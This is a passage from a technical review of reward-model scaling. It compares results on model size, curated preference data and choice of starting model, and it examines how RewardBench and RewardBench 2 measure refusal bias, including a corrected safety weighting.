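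- **Objective tests**, in which an answer key or a program decides which answer is right. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.
- **Subjective tests**, in which the labels come from Chatbot Arena voters, trained annotators or GPT-4. Loss soon stopped falling, and on some tests it rose. The smallest model performed differently from the other two, but there was little difference between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

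These curves mainly show the effect of adding data at a fixed model size. Three model sizes are too few to establish a scaling law for parameter count.

Loss can also rise without accuracy falling. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with a margin of 1 between the two scores in every pair. Its average loss is 0.51. If every margin grows to 3 and the rankings stay the same, accuracy is still 80%, but the loss rises to 0.65 because the wrongly ranked pairs now add much more to it. So a rising loss on the subjective tests doesn't necessarily mean that the models ranked fewer pairs correctly.

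### Style and the flat subjective results

Wang and colleagues suspected that the subjective tests were rewarding style. In one example from Chatbot Arena, a user asks for a proof or disproof of the claim that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The voter chose an answer with a false proof over one with a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13). WorldPM scored the correct answer 2.6 points higher. Because the voter's label marks the other answer as better, WorldPM's correct judgement adds 2.67 to the loss, nearly four times as much as a guess would.

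To measure the role of style, the team counted the tokens, lists, headers and bold phrases in each answer. They then predicted each label from a weighted sum of the reward model's margin and the differences in these features, using the weights that best fitted the test labels. This makes the comparison between models fairer, because a model whose scores depend little on length no longer loses accuracy when the annotators favour long answers.

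With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on Chatbot Arena votes, though it was still slightly worse on GPT-4's labels. The correction made little difference on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators had followed guidelines. Its effect on the other two sets grew with model size and training data, as one would expect if larger models rely less on style while voters and GPT-4 still reward it. But even with the correction, more forum data did not improve the subjective results. The team suspects that forum users and the annotators also disagree about things other than length and formatting.

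Measurements during training support the explanation based on style. Early on, the models correctly ranked 82% of the forum pairs in which the chosen reply was longer, but only 57% of those in which it was shorter. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second slowly rose. The models first learned a shortcut that works for most pairs, then spent much of the remaining training learning the exceptions. The link between length and the models' choices weakened as model size and training data increased, but it stayed stronger than the link between length and the actual votes.

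The team found the same pattern when they used the reward models to pick the best of 256 answers. The 72-billion-parameter model picked shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's picks clearly scored higher on Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is told to value concise answers. On AlpacaEval, whose judge is not told this, they scored higher only after an adjustment for length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a related effect in reinforcement learning, where a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the policy's answers longer and a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

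### Seven billion parameters against 72 billion

WorldPM's most useful evidence about size comes from a control experiment. To test whether forum training helped, Wang and colleagues also trained 7- and 72-billion-parameter reward models without it. Each was trained directly on one of three ordinary preference datasets, which had about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. For each dataset, the two sizes used the same training data and started from models in the same family, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of size.

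The table gives the average accuracy over the three datasets. The last column shows the gain from size after the style correction. All gains are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Test | 7B | 72B | Gain | Gain with style correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes (PPE) | 62.8 | 64.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 helpfulness labels (RMB) | 75.2 | 76.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 58.5 | 60.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
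| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.9 | 59.8 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 65.4 | 73.5 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Chat Hard (RewardBench) | 63.3 | 73.1 | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| Off-topic or wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 70.1 | 81.3 | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Planted factual errors (RM-Bench chat) | 55.4 | 75.2 | 19.8 | 2.1 |

Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters is about 3.4 doublings. On the first two tests, the gain is 0.3 to 0.4 points per doubling, close to the estimates from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is about 2.4 points on general knowledge and between 2.9 and 5.9 points on the three adversarial tests at the bottom. The early fits may have measured the small effect of size on agreement with annotators, but not a much larger effect on the ability to spot particular kinds of error.

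The style correction removes at least half of the gain on each adversarial test and almost none of it on general knowledge. Much of the larger model's advantage on the adversarial tests therefore seems to come from being misled less by length and formatting. The correction may overstate this, because it takes its weights from the test labels. For instance, if wrong answers tend to be longer, the weighted sum can identify many of them by length alone, which helps the weaker model more. On general knowledge, the larger model presumably does better because it knows more of the answers.

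The gain from size also varied between datasets, which the averages don't show. On the Chatbot Arena votes, size added 0.2 points with the smallest dataset and 2.1 with the largest. On general knowledge, it added about 6.8 and 11.0. The gain may depend on having enough data, but the three datasets also differ in quality and subject matter.

### Does judgement "emerge" at large sizes?

Wang and colleagues describe the results on the objective tests as emergence, meaning that an ability appears in large models but not in smaller ones. Their main evidence is that forum training steadily reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's loss on every objective test, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any. The difference between the two models is real, but "emergence" suggests a threshold, and there is little evidence for one.

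The 7-billion-parameter model falls between the other two, improving on some tests and getting worse on others. This is consistent with gradual progress in which easier tests start to benefit at smaller sizes. The team tested no model between 7 and 72 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the change is sudden. Qwen 2.5 includes a 32-billion-parameter model that they could have used to check.

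A gradual rise in accuracy can also look like a sudden change in the direction of the loss curve. Suppose training doubles every margin from 0.5 to 1 without changing any rankings, so models become more confident but no more accurate. The loss rises from 0.70 to 0.76 for a model that ranks 55% of pairs correctly, but falls from 0.60 to 0.56 for a model that ranks 75% correctly. The direction changes somewhere between those two accuracies, without any jump in ability.

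The accuracies in the table fit this gradual picture. On general knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter models averaged 65.4% without any forum training, well above chance. The early 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs also averaged 62.1% across the five objective tests in PPE. Models of this size can clearly judge correctness to some extent, but they seem unable to keep improving at it from millions of forum votes. That is a narrower finding than if the ability to judge correctness emerged only in larger models.

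After about 12.6 million pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss suddenly dropped and its gradients (the signals that determine how far each weight moves) briefly spiked. The paper calls this a "moment of epiphany", and the team thinks the model had found a more general way of representing preferences. A change in the mix of forum posts could also have made the loss drop. Repeating the run with the pairs in a different order would help to separate the two explanations.

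### POLAR and later scaling results

The most precise scaling law for reward models comes from a different training task. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning). Its first stage uses text from a large pool of language models and needs no human labels. The reward model sees a prompt and two answers, and learns to give a higher score when the same language model wrote both than when different ones did. A shorter second stage uses human rankings to teach it which differences matter. The finished reward model needs a reference answer for every prompt and scores a new answer by how closely it resembles the reference.

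The team trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on the first task, and fitted the loss on unseen examples as

L = 0.9 × N^−0.0425

where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling cuts the loss by about 2.9%. Over the whole range, the formula gives a fall from about 0.42 to 0.37. The fit is very close, with an R² of 0.989, where 1 would be perfect. A similar formula relates the loss to the amount of computing power used in training.

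This law describes how well a model can tell whether two answers have the same author, so it doesn't directly predict agreement with human preferences. Dou and colleagues trained full versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, and the two scored about the same on preference tests. On science and engineering questions, for example, they beat the best competing model by 24.9 and 26.2 points. But the larger one trained better policies, and the team concluded that standard preference tests miss some of the differences between reward models.

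The 7-billion-parameter POLAR model also beat a 72-billion-parameter version of WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points, but this is weak evidence that size is unimportant, because POLAR was trained to use a reference answer and a good reference makes the task easier. In the main test, each question came with several ranked answers. POLAR received the top-ranked answer as a reference and had to score the second-ranked answer above the third. The team also tried adding the reference to the competitors' prompts and reported whichever result was better, but those models had never been trained to use one.

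Most of the scaling laws published in 2026 do not predict a reward model's accuracy from its size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) relates the size of a generative reward model to the quality of the stories written by a policy trained on its judgements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) models how much true quality improves as a policy optimises against the reward, and finds that the same type of formula works for scalar reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

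*CodeScaler* (2026) does report accuracy, for a reward model built mainly to judge computer programs. Versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 78.8%, 82.9% and 84.1% on RM-Bench, which also covers chat, mathematics and safety. That is about 2.3 points per doubling, similar to the gain on general knowledge in the WorldPM experiment. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, slightly more than a doubling, added 4.0 points, while going from 4 to 8 billion added only 1.2. With one model at each size, it is hard to tell whether the benefit was levelling off or the training runs varied.

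## Can better data or a better starting model make up for size?

Better data can make up for a large difference in size. In 2025 Skywork AI released a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters that averages 75.2% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, INF-ORM, has 70 billion parameters and averages 73.8%. The starting model matters too, since reward models of nearly the same size, trained on the same pairs, can differ by ten points if they start from different language models. Size still helps when the data and the model family stay the same, but going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds only three or four points on RewardBench 2.

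### How Skywork curated 26 million pairs

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of the pairs. The team then had to work out which labels to trust, with fewer than 20 annotators.

They began with fewer than a million pairs and worked through them in eight rounds. Language models first attached notes to each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user probably wanted, and how to judge that pair. Annotators corrected the notes and chose the better answer. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. The team called these human labels "gold".

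Each round had three steps:

1. The team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. For every gold pair that the reward model ranked wrongly, the system fetched eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For a pair ranked correctly with probability p, it fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a correct ranking at 90% confidence brought in only one.
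3. A group of language models voted on the label of each new pair, after reading up to eight similar gold examples.

This focused the labelling on the reward model's weaknesses and let a small number of human judgements guide the labels of many pairs that no annotator had read.

The remaining tens of millions of pairs got no new human labels. The team trained a separate reward model on the gold pairs alone, then kept a pair only if its existing label matched the ranking from this model and from either the language models or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. This left about 26 million pairs. When people checked a random sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and disagreed with 92% of those it marked as wrong.

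The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. That implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human labels, less than half a percent of the final dataset.

### A 1.7-billion-parameter model against a 70-billion-parameter one

The team trained eight reward models on the resulting data, all with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Four of them start from models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, so these four share their training data, training method and most of their design.

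| Benchmark | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | INF-ORM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 95.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| PPE Preference | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 64.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 68.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 64.4 |
| RMB | 74.5 | 78.1 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 70.5 |
| RM-Bench | 74.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
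| JudgeBench | 67.6 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| Average | 70.9 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 73.8 |

The 70-billion-parameter model beats the 1.7-billion-parameter one only on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Its developers trained it on Skywork's earlier preference data. Models trained on that data tend to do better on those two benchmarks than on others, so some of its lead may come from the data. Some may also come from size, because the Qwen3 models improve most on RewardBench 2 as they get larger.

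Within the Qwen3 series, the average rises by 8.4 points from the smallest model to the largest, or about 2.2 points per doubling. The gain per doubling shrinks from 2.9 points at the small end of the series to 1.5 between 4 and 8 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, about three-fifths of the improvement comes from pairs in which the wrong answer has the more impressive style. Accuracy rises from 54.8% to 70.1% on these pairs, from 78.0% to 85.7% on pairs with matching styles, and from 90.3% to 91.9% on the easy pairs. In the WorldPM experiment, larger models were also less easily misled by style.

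### Why uncurated data did so little

Liu and colleagues tested their pipeline on an early mixture of 16 million pairs. The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the starting data, and on all the data accumulated by the end of the eight rounds.

| Treatment of the data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, nothing removed | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
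| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, and discarded pairs put back with their labels swapped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data did not improve the model. Training on 39 public datasets together also didn't beat training on the best one alone. When the team trained a separate reward model on each dataset, the models' average scores ranged from 44.8% to 69.4%, while the one trained on all 39 averaged 68.9%. Anthropic's early formula, in which doubling the data added about a point, came from comparisons collected for the purpose and evidently doesn't apply to whatever pairs happen to be available.

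Swapping the labels of discarded pairs helped at every stage, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong. In the final series, adding the 14 million discarded pairs back with swapped labels raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 85.8% to 88.6%. The team had not checked these pairs thoroughly, so it released that model only as an experiment.

Human labels were useful mainly when annotators had help. In a test limited to one round, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The improvement was 1.1 points when annotators also had the notes, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, with search engines and language models. The 0.4-point gain may not be real, because results for the three groups of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test.

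An 8-billion-parameter model scored a higher average than INF-ORM after training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the 16-million-pair mixture. This average leaves out RewardBench 2, which did not yet exist. The team took the score partway through one long training run. All 290,000 pairs were curated, so a random 1.8% of the public data would not do as well.

More curated data still helped after that point. The finished Llama model of the same size trained on about 90 times as many pairs and scores about 12 points higher on the same six benchmarks. That works out to a little under two points per doubling of the data, although the two runs used different versions of the dataset.

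Even so, the small models depended on much larger ones for their training data. The labels came partly from a group of language models that included GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, so a developer without access to large models could not have produced the same data. When Liu and colleagues had the whole group vote on the benchmarks directly, it averaged 86.0%, almost the same as the 85.8% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The group did better on tests with verifiable answers, and the reward model did better on most of the others. The curated data seems to have transferred much of the large models' judgement, corrected by people, to a model that is far cheaper to run.

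### The choice of starting model

Liu and colleagues also trained reward models from other language models on their curated data. Among those with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8%, Gemma 2 82.8%, Qwen3 79.3% and Qwen 2.5 75.4%. The 10.4-point gap between the best and the worst is larger than the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, which differ thirteenfold in size. A Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters averaged 76.3%, slightly more than Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion.

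Other starting models sometimes make better reward models than Llama. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) noted that more than half of the 30 leading models on RewardBench were built on Llama 3. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, all on the same small dataset, and tested them on RewardBench. The best alternative of similar size beat the Llama model by 3% to 14% in relative terms, and Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently beat Llama. But in Skywork's experiments, which used much more data, Llama 3.1 beat both.

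Ahrabian and colleagues also tried to predict a reward model's score from its starting model's results on 33 ordinary benchmarks and some training statistics. Their best formula used only five inputs: two coding tests, a test of detecting toxic language, a test of instruction following, and the number of parameters. Size therefore added some information beyond the four test scores, but it was far from sufficient on its own.

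### Controlled training at 8 and 70 billion parameters

The best evidence on how data, starting model and size compare comes from Malik and colleagues, the RewardBench 2 team. They trained about 120 reward models with roughly 8 billion parameters and five with 70 billion, varying the starting model, preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The two preference datasets were the Allen Institute's Tulu mixture, with 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork's earlier mixture, with about 80,000 pairs. The table gives the best average RewardBench 2 score for each combination.

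| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | – | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after fine-tuning on example answers (SFT) | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | – | – | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
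| Tulu 3 70B, after SFT | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

A base model has learned only to continue text, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and later training stages turn it into an assistant. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both trained from the same Llama base model, so their differences come from this later training. At 8 billion parameters, starting from Llama Instruct instead of the base model raised the reward model's score by 7.9 points. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the score by 3.3 points for Llama Instruct and 4.0 for Tulu SFT. An 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama Instruct scores slightly higher than a 70-billion-parameter one built on Tulu SFT and trained on the same pairs.

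The two studies disagree about which stage is best. Ahrabian and colleagues found that SFT raised the RewardBench score from 72.9% to 84.2%, but that starting from the later Tulu 3 versions lowered it to 81.6% (after DPO) and 80.2% (after reinforcement learning). Malik and colleagues found that the three versions performed about equally well. The benchmarks may explain some of the difference, because RewardBench 2, unlike the original, has a Factuality domain, where the version after reinforcement learning scored three points higher than the SFT version. The data may also matter, since a reward model trained on few pairs presumably depends more on what its starting model has already learned. Both studies agree that a base model is a poor starting point.

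Data mattered about as much. For the 8-billion-parameter Tulu SFT model, adding Skywork's 80,000 pairs to the Tulu mixture raised the average score by 4.7 points, while moving to 70 billion parameters with the Tulu mixture alone raised it by 2.7. Combining the datasets beat using either alone for every starting model tested, because Skywork's data helps most with Focus and Safety and the Tulu data helps most with Factuality. With both, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu SFT model kept most of each benefit, scoring 88.9% on Focus and 73.3% on Factuality.

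### Where the larger models lost ground

The averages hide large gains and losses. The table shows how many points the 70-billion-parameter models gained or lost in four domains, compared with the smaller model from the same family and stage.

| Starting model and data | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, both datasets | +7.0 | −2.5 | −4.2 | +11.9 |
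| Tulu SFT, both datasets | +7.5 | −1.9 | −11.1 | +22.5 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu data only | +5.3 | −3.1 | −8.1 | +17.0 |

Math also improved in all three comparisons, and Safety changed little. Much of the overall gain comes from Ties, a small domain whose result depends partly on how far apart the reward model's scores are. Without Ties, the average rises from 72.1% to 73.6% for Llama Instruct and only from 69.7% to 70.0% for Tulu SFT with both datasets.

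The most surprising change is in Focus, which fell from 88.9% to 77.8% in the larger Tulu model trained on both datasets. Focus has 495 items, so an 11-point drop is too large to be explained by the selection of test items. Other experiments showed the opposite. In the Skywork series, Focus rose from 79.4% to 96.4% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, and WorldPM's larger models did much better on similar tests of off-topic answers.

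Training settings may explain why the larger Tulu model scored lower on Focus than the smaller one. In three of Malik and colleagues' experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, a second pass through the data raised Focus by 11 to 13 points, about the same as the gap between the two Tulu models. If the larger model made fewer passes than the smaller one, the gap may have little to do with size.

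The comparison also favors the smaller models because Malik and colleagues reported the best run for each combination and had many more runs to choose from at 8 billion parameters than at 70 billion. A 70-billion-parameter run took 1,280 GPU hours, compared with 64 per pass for a small one, so they tried only a few settings at the larger size. With equal tuning, the larger models would probably have gained somewhat more than three or four points.

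### What size adds, and why leaderboards cannot show it

Malik and colleagues' results work out at 0.9 to 1.3 points per doubling on RewardBench 2, since going from 8 to 70 billion parameters is about 3.1 doublings. The Qwen3 reward models gained much more on the same benchmark at smaller sizes, about 5 points per doubling up to 4 billion parameters and 2.7 from 4 to 8 billion. These figures suggest that each doubling adds less as models grow, but the two sets of results come from different data and model families.

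Skywork's Llama models don't fit that pattern. Their averages across seven benchmarks were 72.3%, 77.1% and 85.8% at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, so accuracy rose about twice as much per doubling in size from 3 to 8 billion as from 1 to 3 billion. But the two smaller models start from Llama 3.2 and the largest from Llama 3.1, so a difference between the releases could account for some of the larger gain.

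This problem is much worse on a leaderboard. INF-ORM scores 2.9 points higher than Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but 1.4 points lower than the 1.7-billion-parameter version and 12 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter Llama version. INF-ORM is larger than all three, so the first comparison suggests that more parameters help and the other two suggest that they hurt. INF-ORM's data is also older and probably much worse than Skywork's. *CodeScaler* provides a smaller example. Its 4-billion-parameter model beats an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on RM-Bench by 1.4 points, although larger models did better within its own series.

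Liu and colleagues limited their main series to 8 billion parameters, citing the cost of training and the difficulty of using larger models in practice, and the largest of their additional models has only 9 billion. Their best data therefore appears only in small models, which makes size look less useful than it is. Statistical adjustment cannot correct for this without a large model trained on the same data, and adding more models to the leaderboard would not necessarily help. The direct test would be to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the same 26 million pairs, starting from the same model family and training stage as the 8-billion-parameter one.

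## Do reward models favour refusals?

Reward models vary in whether they favour refusals. Some score a refusal above an answer even when the request is harmless, others score a harmful answer to a dangerous request above a refusal, and the best judge most cases of both kinds correctly. Training data and the choice of starting model seem to explain more of this variation than size does. RewardBench contains pairs that expose both faults, but RewardBench 2 gives full marks on safety to a reward model that always picks the refusal.

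### The safety pairs in RewardBench

Of the 740 pairs in the Safety section, 490 have a refusal as the right answer and 250 have a compliant one.

Lambert and colleagues built 200 of the pairs themselves, half from dangerous requests and half from offensive ones. The chat model Zephyr-7B-beta was inconsistent at producing the harmful text they needed for the rejected answers, so they switched to dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b, which has deliberately weak safeguards. Another 136 pairs use prompts from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of questions that assistants should refuse.

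The remaining 404 come from XSTest, in which Röttger and colleagues matched harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe prompts that resemble them. For each of XSTest's 450 prompts, RewardBench looked through existing answers for one that complied and one that refused. It found no suitable pair for 46 prompts, all unsafe. It kept XSTest's classification of debatable prompts, so a question about violence in a fictional story counts as one to answer.

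The results showed three patterns of behaviour, and the table gives one example of each. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Source of the prompts | Pairs | Right answer | Starling-RM-34B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | UltraRM-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | Refusal | 84.0 | 93.0 | 18.0 |
| Offensive requests | 100 | Refusal | 97.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 154 | Refusal | 97.4 | 80.5 | 66.2 |
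| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | Refusal | 61.8 | 90.4 | 37.5 |
| XSTest, safe prompts | 250 | Compliance | 93.6 | 41.6 | 94.8 |

Starling-RM-34B is balanced, preferring the refusal for most of the unsafe prompts but for only 16 of the 250 safe ones. It did worst on Do-Not-Answer, where it preferred the harmful answer in 38% of pairs.

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat tends to favour refusals. It did well where a refusal was right, but it also preferred the refusal for 146 of the 250 safe prompts.

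UltraRM-13B tends to favour compliance. It scores 18% on dangerous requests, where guessing would score about 50%, so it usually prefers the harmful text. Lambert and colleagues attribute this pattern to training for helpfulness "without a strong notion of safety". They point out that this isn't always a defect, because some developers filter harmful outputs with a separate classifier, and a reward model built for such a system may not need to judge safety.

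Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is an implicit reward model, and its developers did not clearly document which reference model they used. When the RewardBench team deliberately used the wrong reference model for other DPO models, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Qwen scored at least 80% on every group of unsafe prompts, which looks too consistent to be guessing, but a mismatched reference model could still have distorted its results.

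Length is the other complication. The benchmark's scoring file on Hugging Face sorts the groups of pairs by length bias, and its labels imply that the right answer tends to be shorter when it is a refusal and longer when it is a compliant answer to a safe prompt. A reward model that simply preferred longer answers would therefore appear to favour compliance, which could account for part of UltraRM's pattern. Pairs with a long, explanatory refusal and a short compliant answer would help to separate the two preferences.

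### An error that rewarded refusing

A single safety score can hide a reward model's strong preference for refusals, because the benchmark has almost twice as many prompts to refuse as to answer and its Safety score weights each group by its number of pairs. By the true counts, a model that always preferred the refusal would get 490 of 740 pairs right, or 66%, while one that always preferred compliance would get 34%.

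The original leaderboard favoured refusals even more. According to a note in the scoring file, the weights for the two XSTest groups "were accidentally swapped" until 9 September 2024, so the unsafe prompts counted as 250 pairs and the safe ones as 154. With those weights, always refusing would have scored 586 out of 740, or 79%. The code change *Update src/constants.py*, by the user natolambert, corrects the same swap in a related leaderboard and shows both the old and new weights.

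The Safety scores in the RewardBench paper match the swapped weights. Seven of the paper's twenty leading open models scored lower on Safety than a grader that always preferred refusals would have. The next table shows some of the scores recalculated from the results for each group. In the last column, prompts to refuse and prompts to answer have equal weight, so a grader that always prefers refusals, or never does, gets 50%.

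| Reward model | Refusal is right | Compliance is right | Safety, as published | Safety, corrected weights | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 92.2 | 87.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.7 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 89.0 | 56.8 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 86.3 | 41.6 | 76.3 | 71.2 | 64.0 |
| UltraRM-13B | 39.2 | 94.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
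| Always prefers refusal | 100 | 0 | 79.2 | 66.2 | 50.0 |
| Always prefers compliance | 0 | 100 | 20.8 | 33.8 | 50.0 |

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is 22 points ahead of UltraRM-13B in the published scores but three points behind with equal weights. The two models are about equally good at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, and most of the published gap comes from whether their mistakes favour refusing or answering. StableLM 2 12B Chat also scores much higher in the published column than in the last one. It ranks nearly nine in ten of the unsafe prompts correctly but little more than half of the safe ones.

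The scores of ArmoRM and Starling-RM-34B change by less than three points, because both models do well on both kinds of prompt. The correction still affects comparisons between papers. It accounts for the drop in ArmoRM's overall score on the four main sections, from 90.8% in Skywork's 2024 paper to 90.4% in the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues.

Equal weighting isn't right for every developer. A developer whose users rarely make dangerous requests may care more about over-refusal, while one building a public service may care more about the rare dangerous answer. Reporting the two accuracies separately lets each developer choose how to weight them.

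### RewardBench 2 cannot detect over-refusal

Every safety item in RewardBench 2 has a refusal as its one right answer, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. Malik and colleagues describe these items as a test of whether reward models correctly comply with or refuse requests, but none of them has a harmless prompt for which a refusal is wrong.

The team tried to avoid disputed cases. It took its categories from CoCoNot, an earlier collection of requests that assistants should not simply fulfil, and left out the categories on which developers disagree most, such as subjective questions and requests that treat the assistant as a person. But some of the remaining items are borderline. In the paper's example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The answer marked correct declines and warns of infection and scarring, while the three marked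 wrong give instructions. Many people would prefer instructions with a good section on hygiene, but a reward model that scored instructions above the refusal would lose the point.

A reward model can also get these items right without judging safety. Most recent language models correctly refused the prompts, so the team got compliant answers from weak models (one had only half a billion parameters), models with poor safeguards, and other models given special instructions to make them produce harmful answers. The refusal may therefore be better written than the answers it is compared with, and a reward model that prefers good writing would favour it.

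This makes the scores hard to interpret. The best scalar reward model in the paper, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 96.7% on Safety. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both used as judges, scored 89.5% and 88.1%. They may have scored lower because they are worse at recognising harmful answers, or because they are more willing to help with requests like the one about the tattoo gun. Malik and colleagues add that the companies' safety filters may have blocked some prompts before the judges could respond.

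The same problem affects the large safety gain that Yue and colleagues got by adding guidance to a judge's prompt, because guidance that amounted to "choose the refusal" would have scored 100%.

RM-Bench avoids this problem. According to Wang and colleagues, its safety section includes both harmful questions and ones that only seem harmful. It scores the two groups separately, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get every harmful question right and every seemingly harmful one wrong. However, RM-Bench draws on much the same prompts as the original RewardBench, so agreement between the two benchmarks is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests.

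### Does size help?

Larger reward models are not consistently better on safety. The table shows RewardBench 2 Safety scores for models that differ in size but share training data and model family. The first three rows come from Malik and colleagues' training runs, and the last two from Skywork's second series of reward models.

| Series | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
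| Llama 3.1 Instruct, both datasets | 89.6 (8B) | 88.4 (70B) | −1.2 |
| Tulu 3 SFT, both datasets | 89.8 (8B) | 86.9 (70B) | −2.9 |
| Tulu 3 SFT, Tulu data only | 81.1 (8B) | 83.1 (70B) | +2.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 84.4 (0.6B) | 94.0 (8B) | +9.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3 | 93.1 (3B) | 96.7 (8B) | +3.6 |

The changes between 8 and 70 billion parameters are small enough to be due to chance. With 450 items, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and training settings add variation. When Malik and colleagues trained a reward model from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on the Tulu data, a second pass through the data lowered its Safety score from 88.0% to 78.4%. This 9.6-point drop is more than three times the largest change in the first three rows.

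The gain in the Qwen3 series is too large to explain in this way. Most of it had come by the version with 4 billion parameters, which scored 92.2%. The smallest models may be too weak to recognise a harmful request or answer reliably, a problem that would largely disappear after a few doublings in size. But because the right answer is always a refusal, the rise could also reflect a growing preference for refusals, and RewardBench 2 can't distinguish between these explanations.

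Results on the original RewardBench were also mixed. Safety scores rose with size in the Tulu 2 family but not consistently in Qwen 1.5. The largest Tulu 2 model ranked responses correctly for 90% of the safe prompts and 81% of the unsafe ones, so its score did not come just from favouring refusals. Among language models used as judges, Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging, scored 78.7%, while Llama 3 70B Instruct, a general chat model ten times as large, scored 69.2%.

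WorldPM's control experiment is more informative because it tested both harmlessness and prompts that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, the smallest of their three preference datasets. The larger model was more accurate on the RM-Bench prompts that a model should answer (95.5%, compared with 90.5%) but less accurate on the harmlessness part of RMB (69.4%, compared with 72.7%). A stronger preference for compliance in the larger model would explain both differences. HelpSteer2 consists mainly of ordinary requests, and the larger model may have learned more thoroughly from it that helpful answers are preferred.

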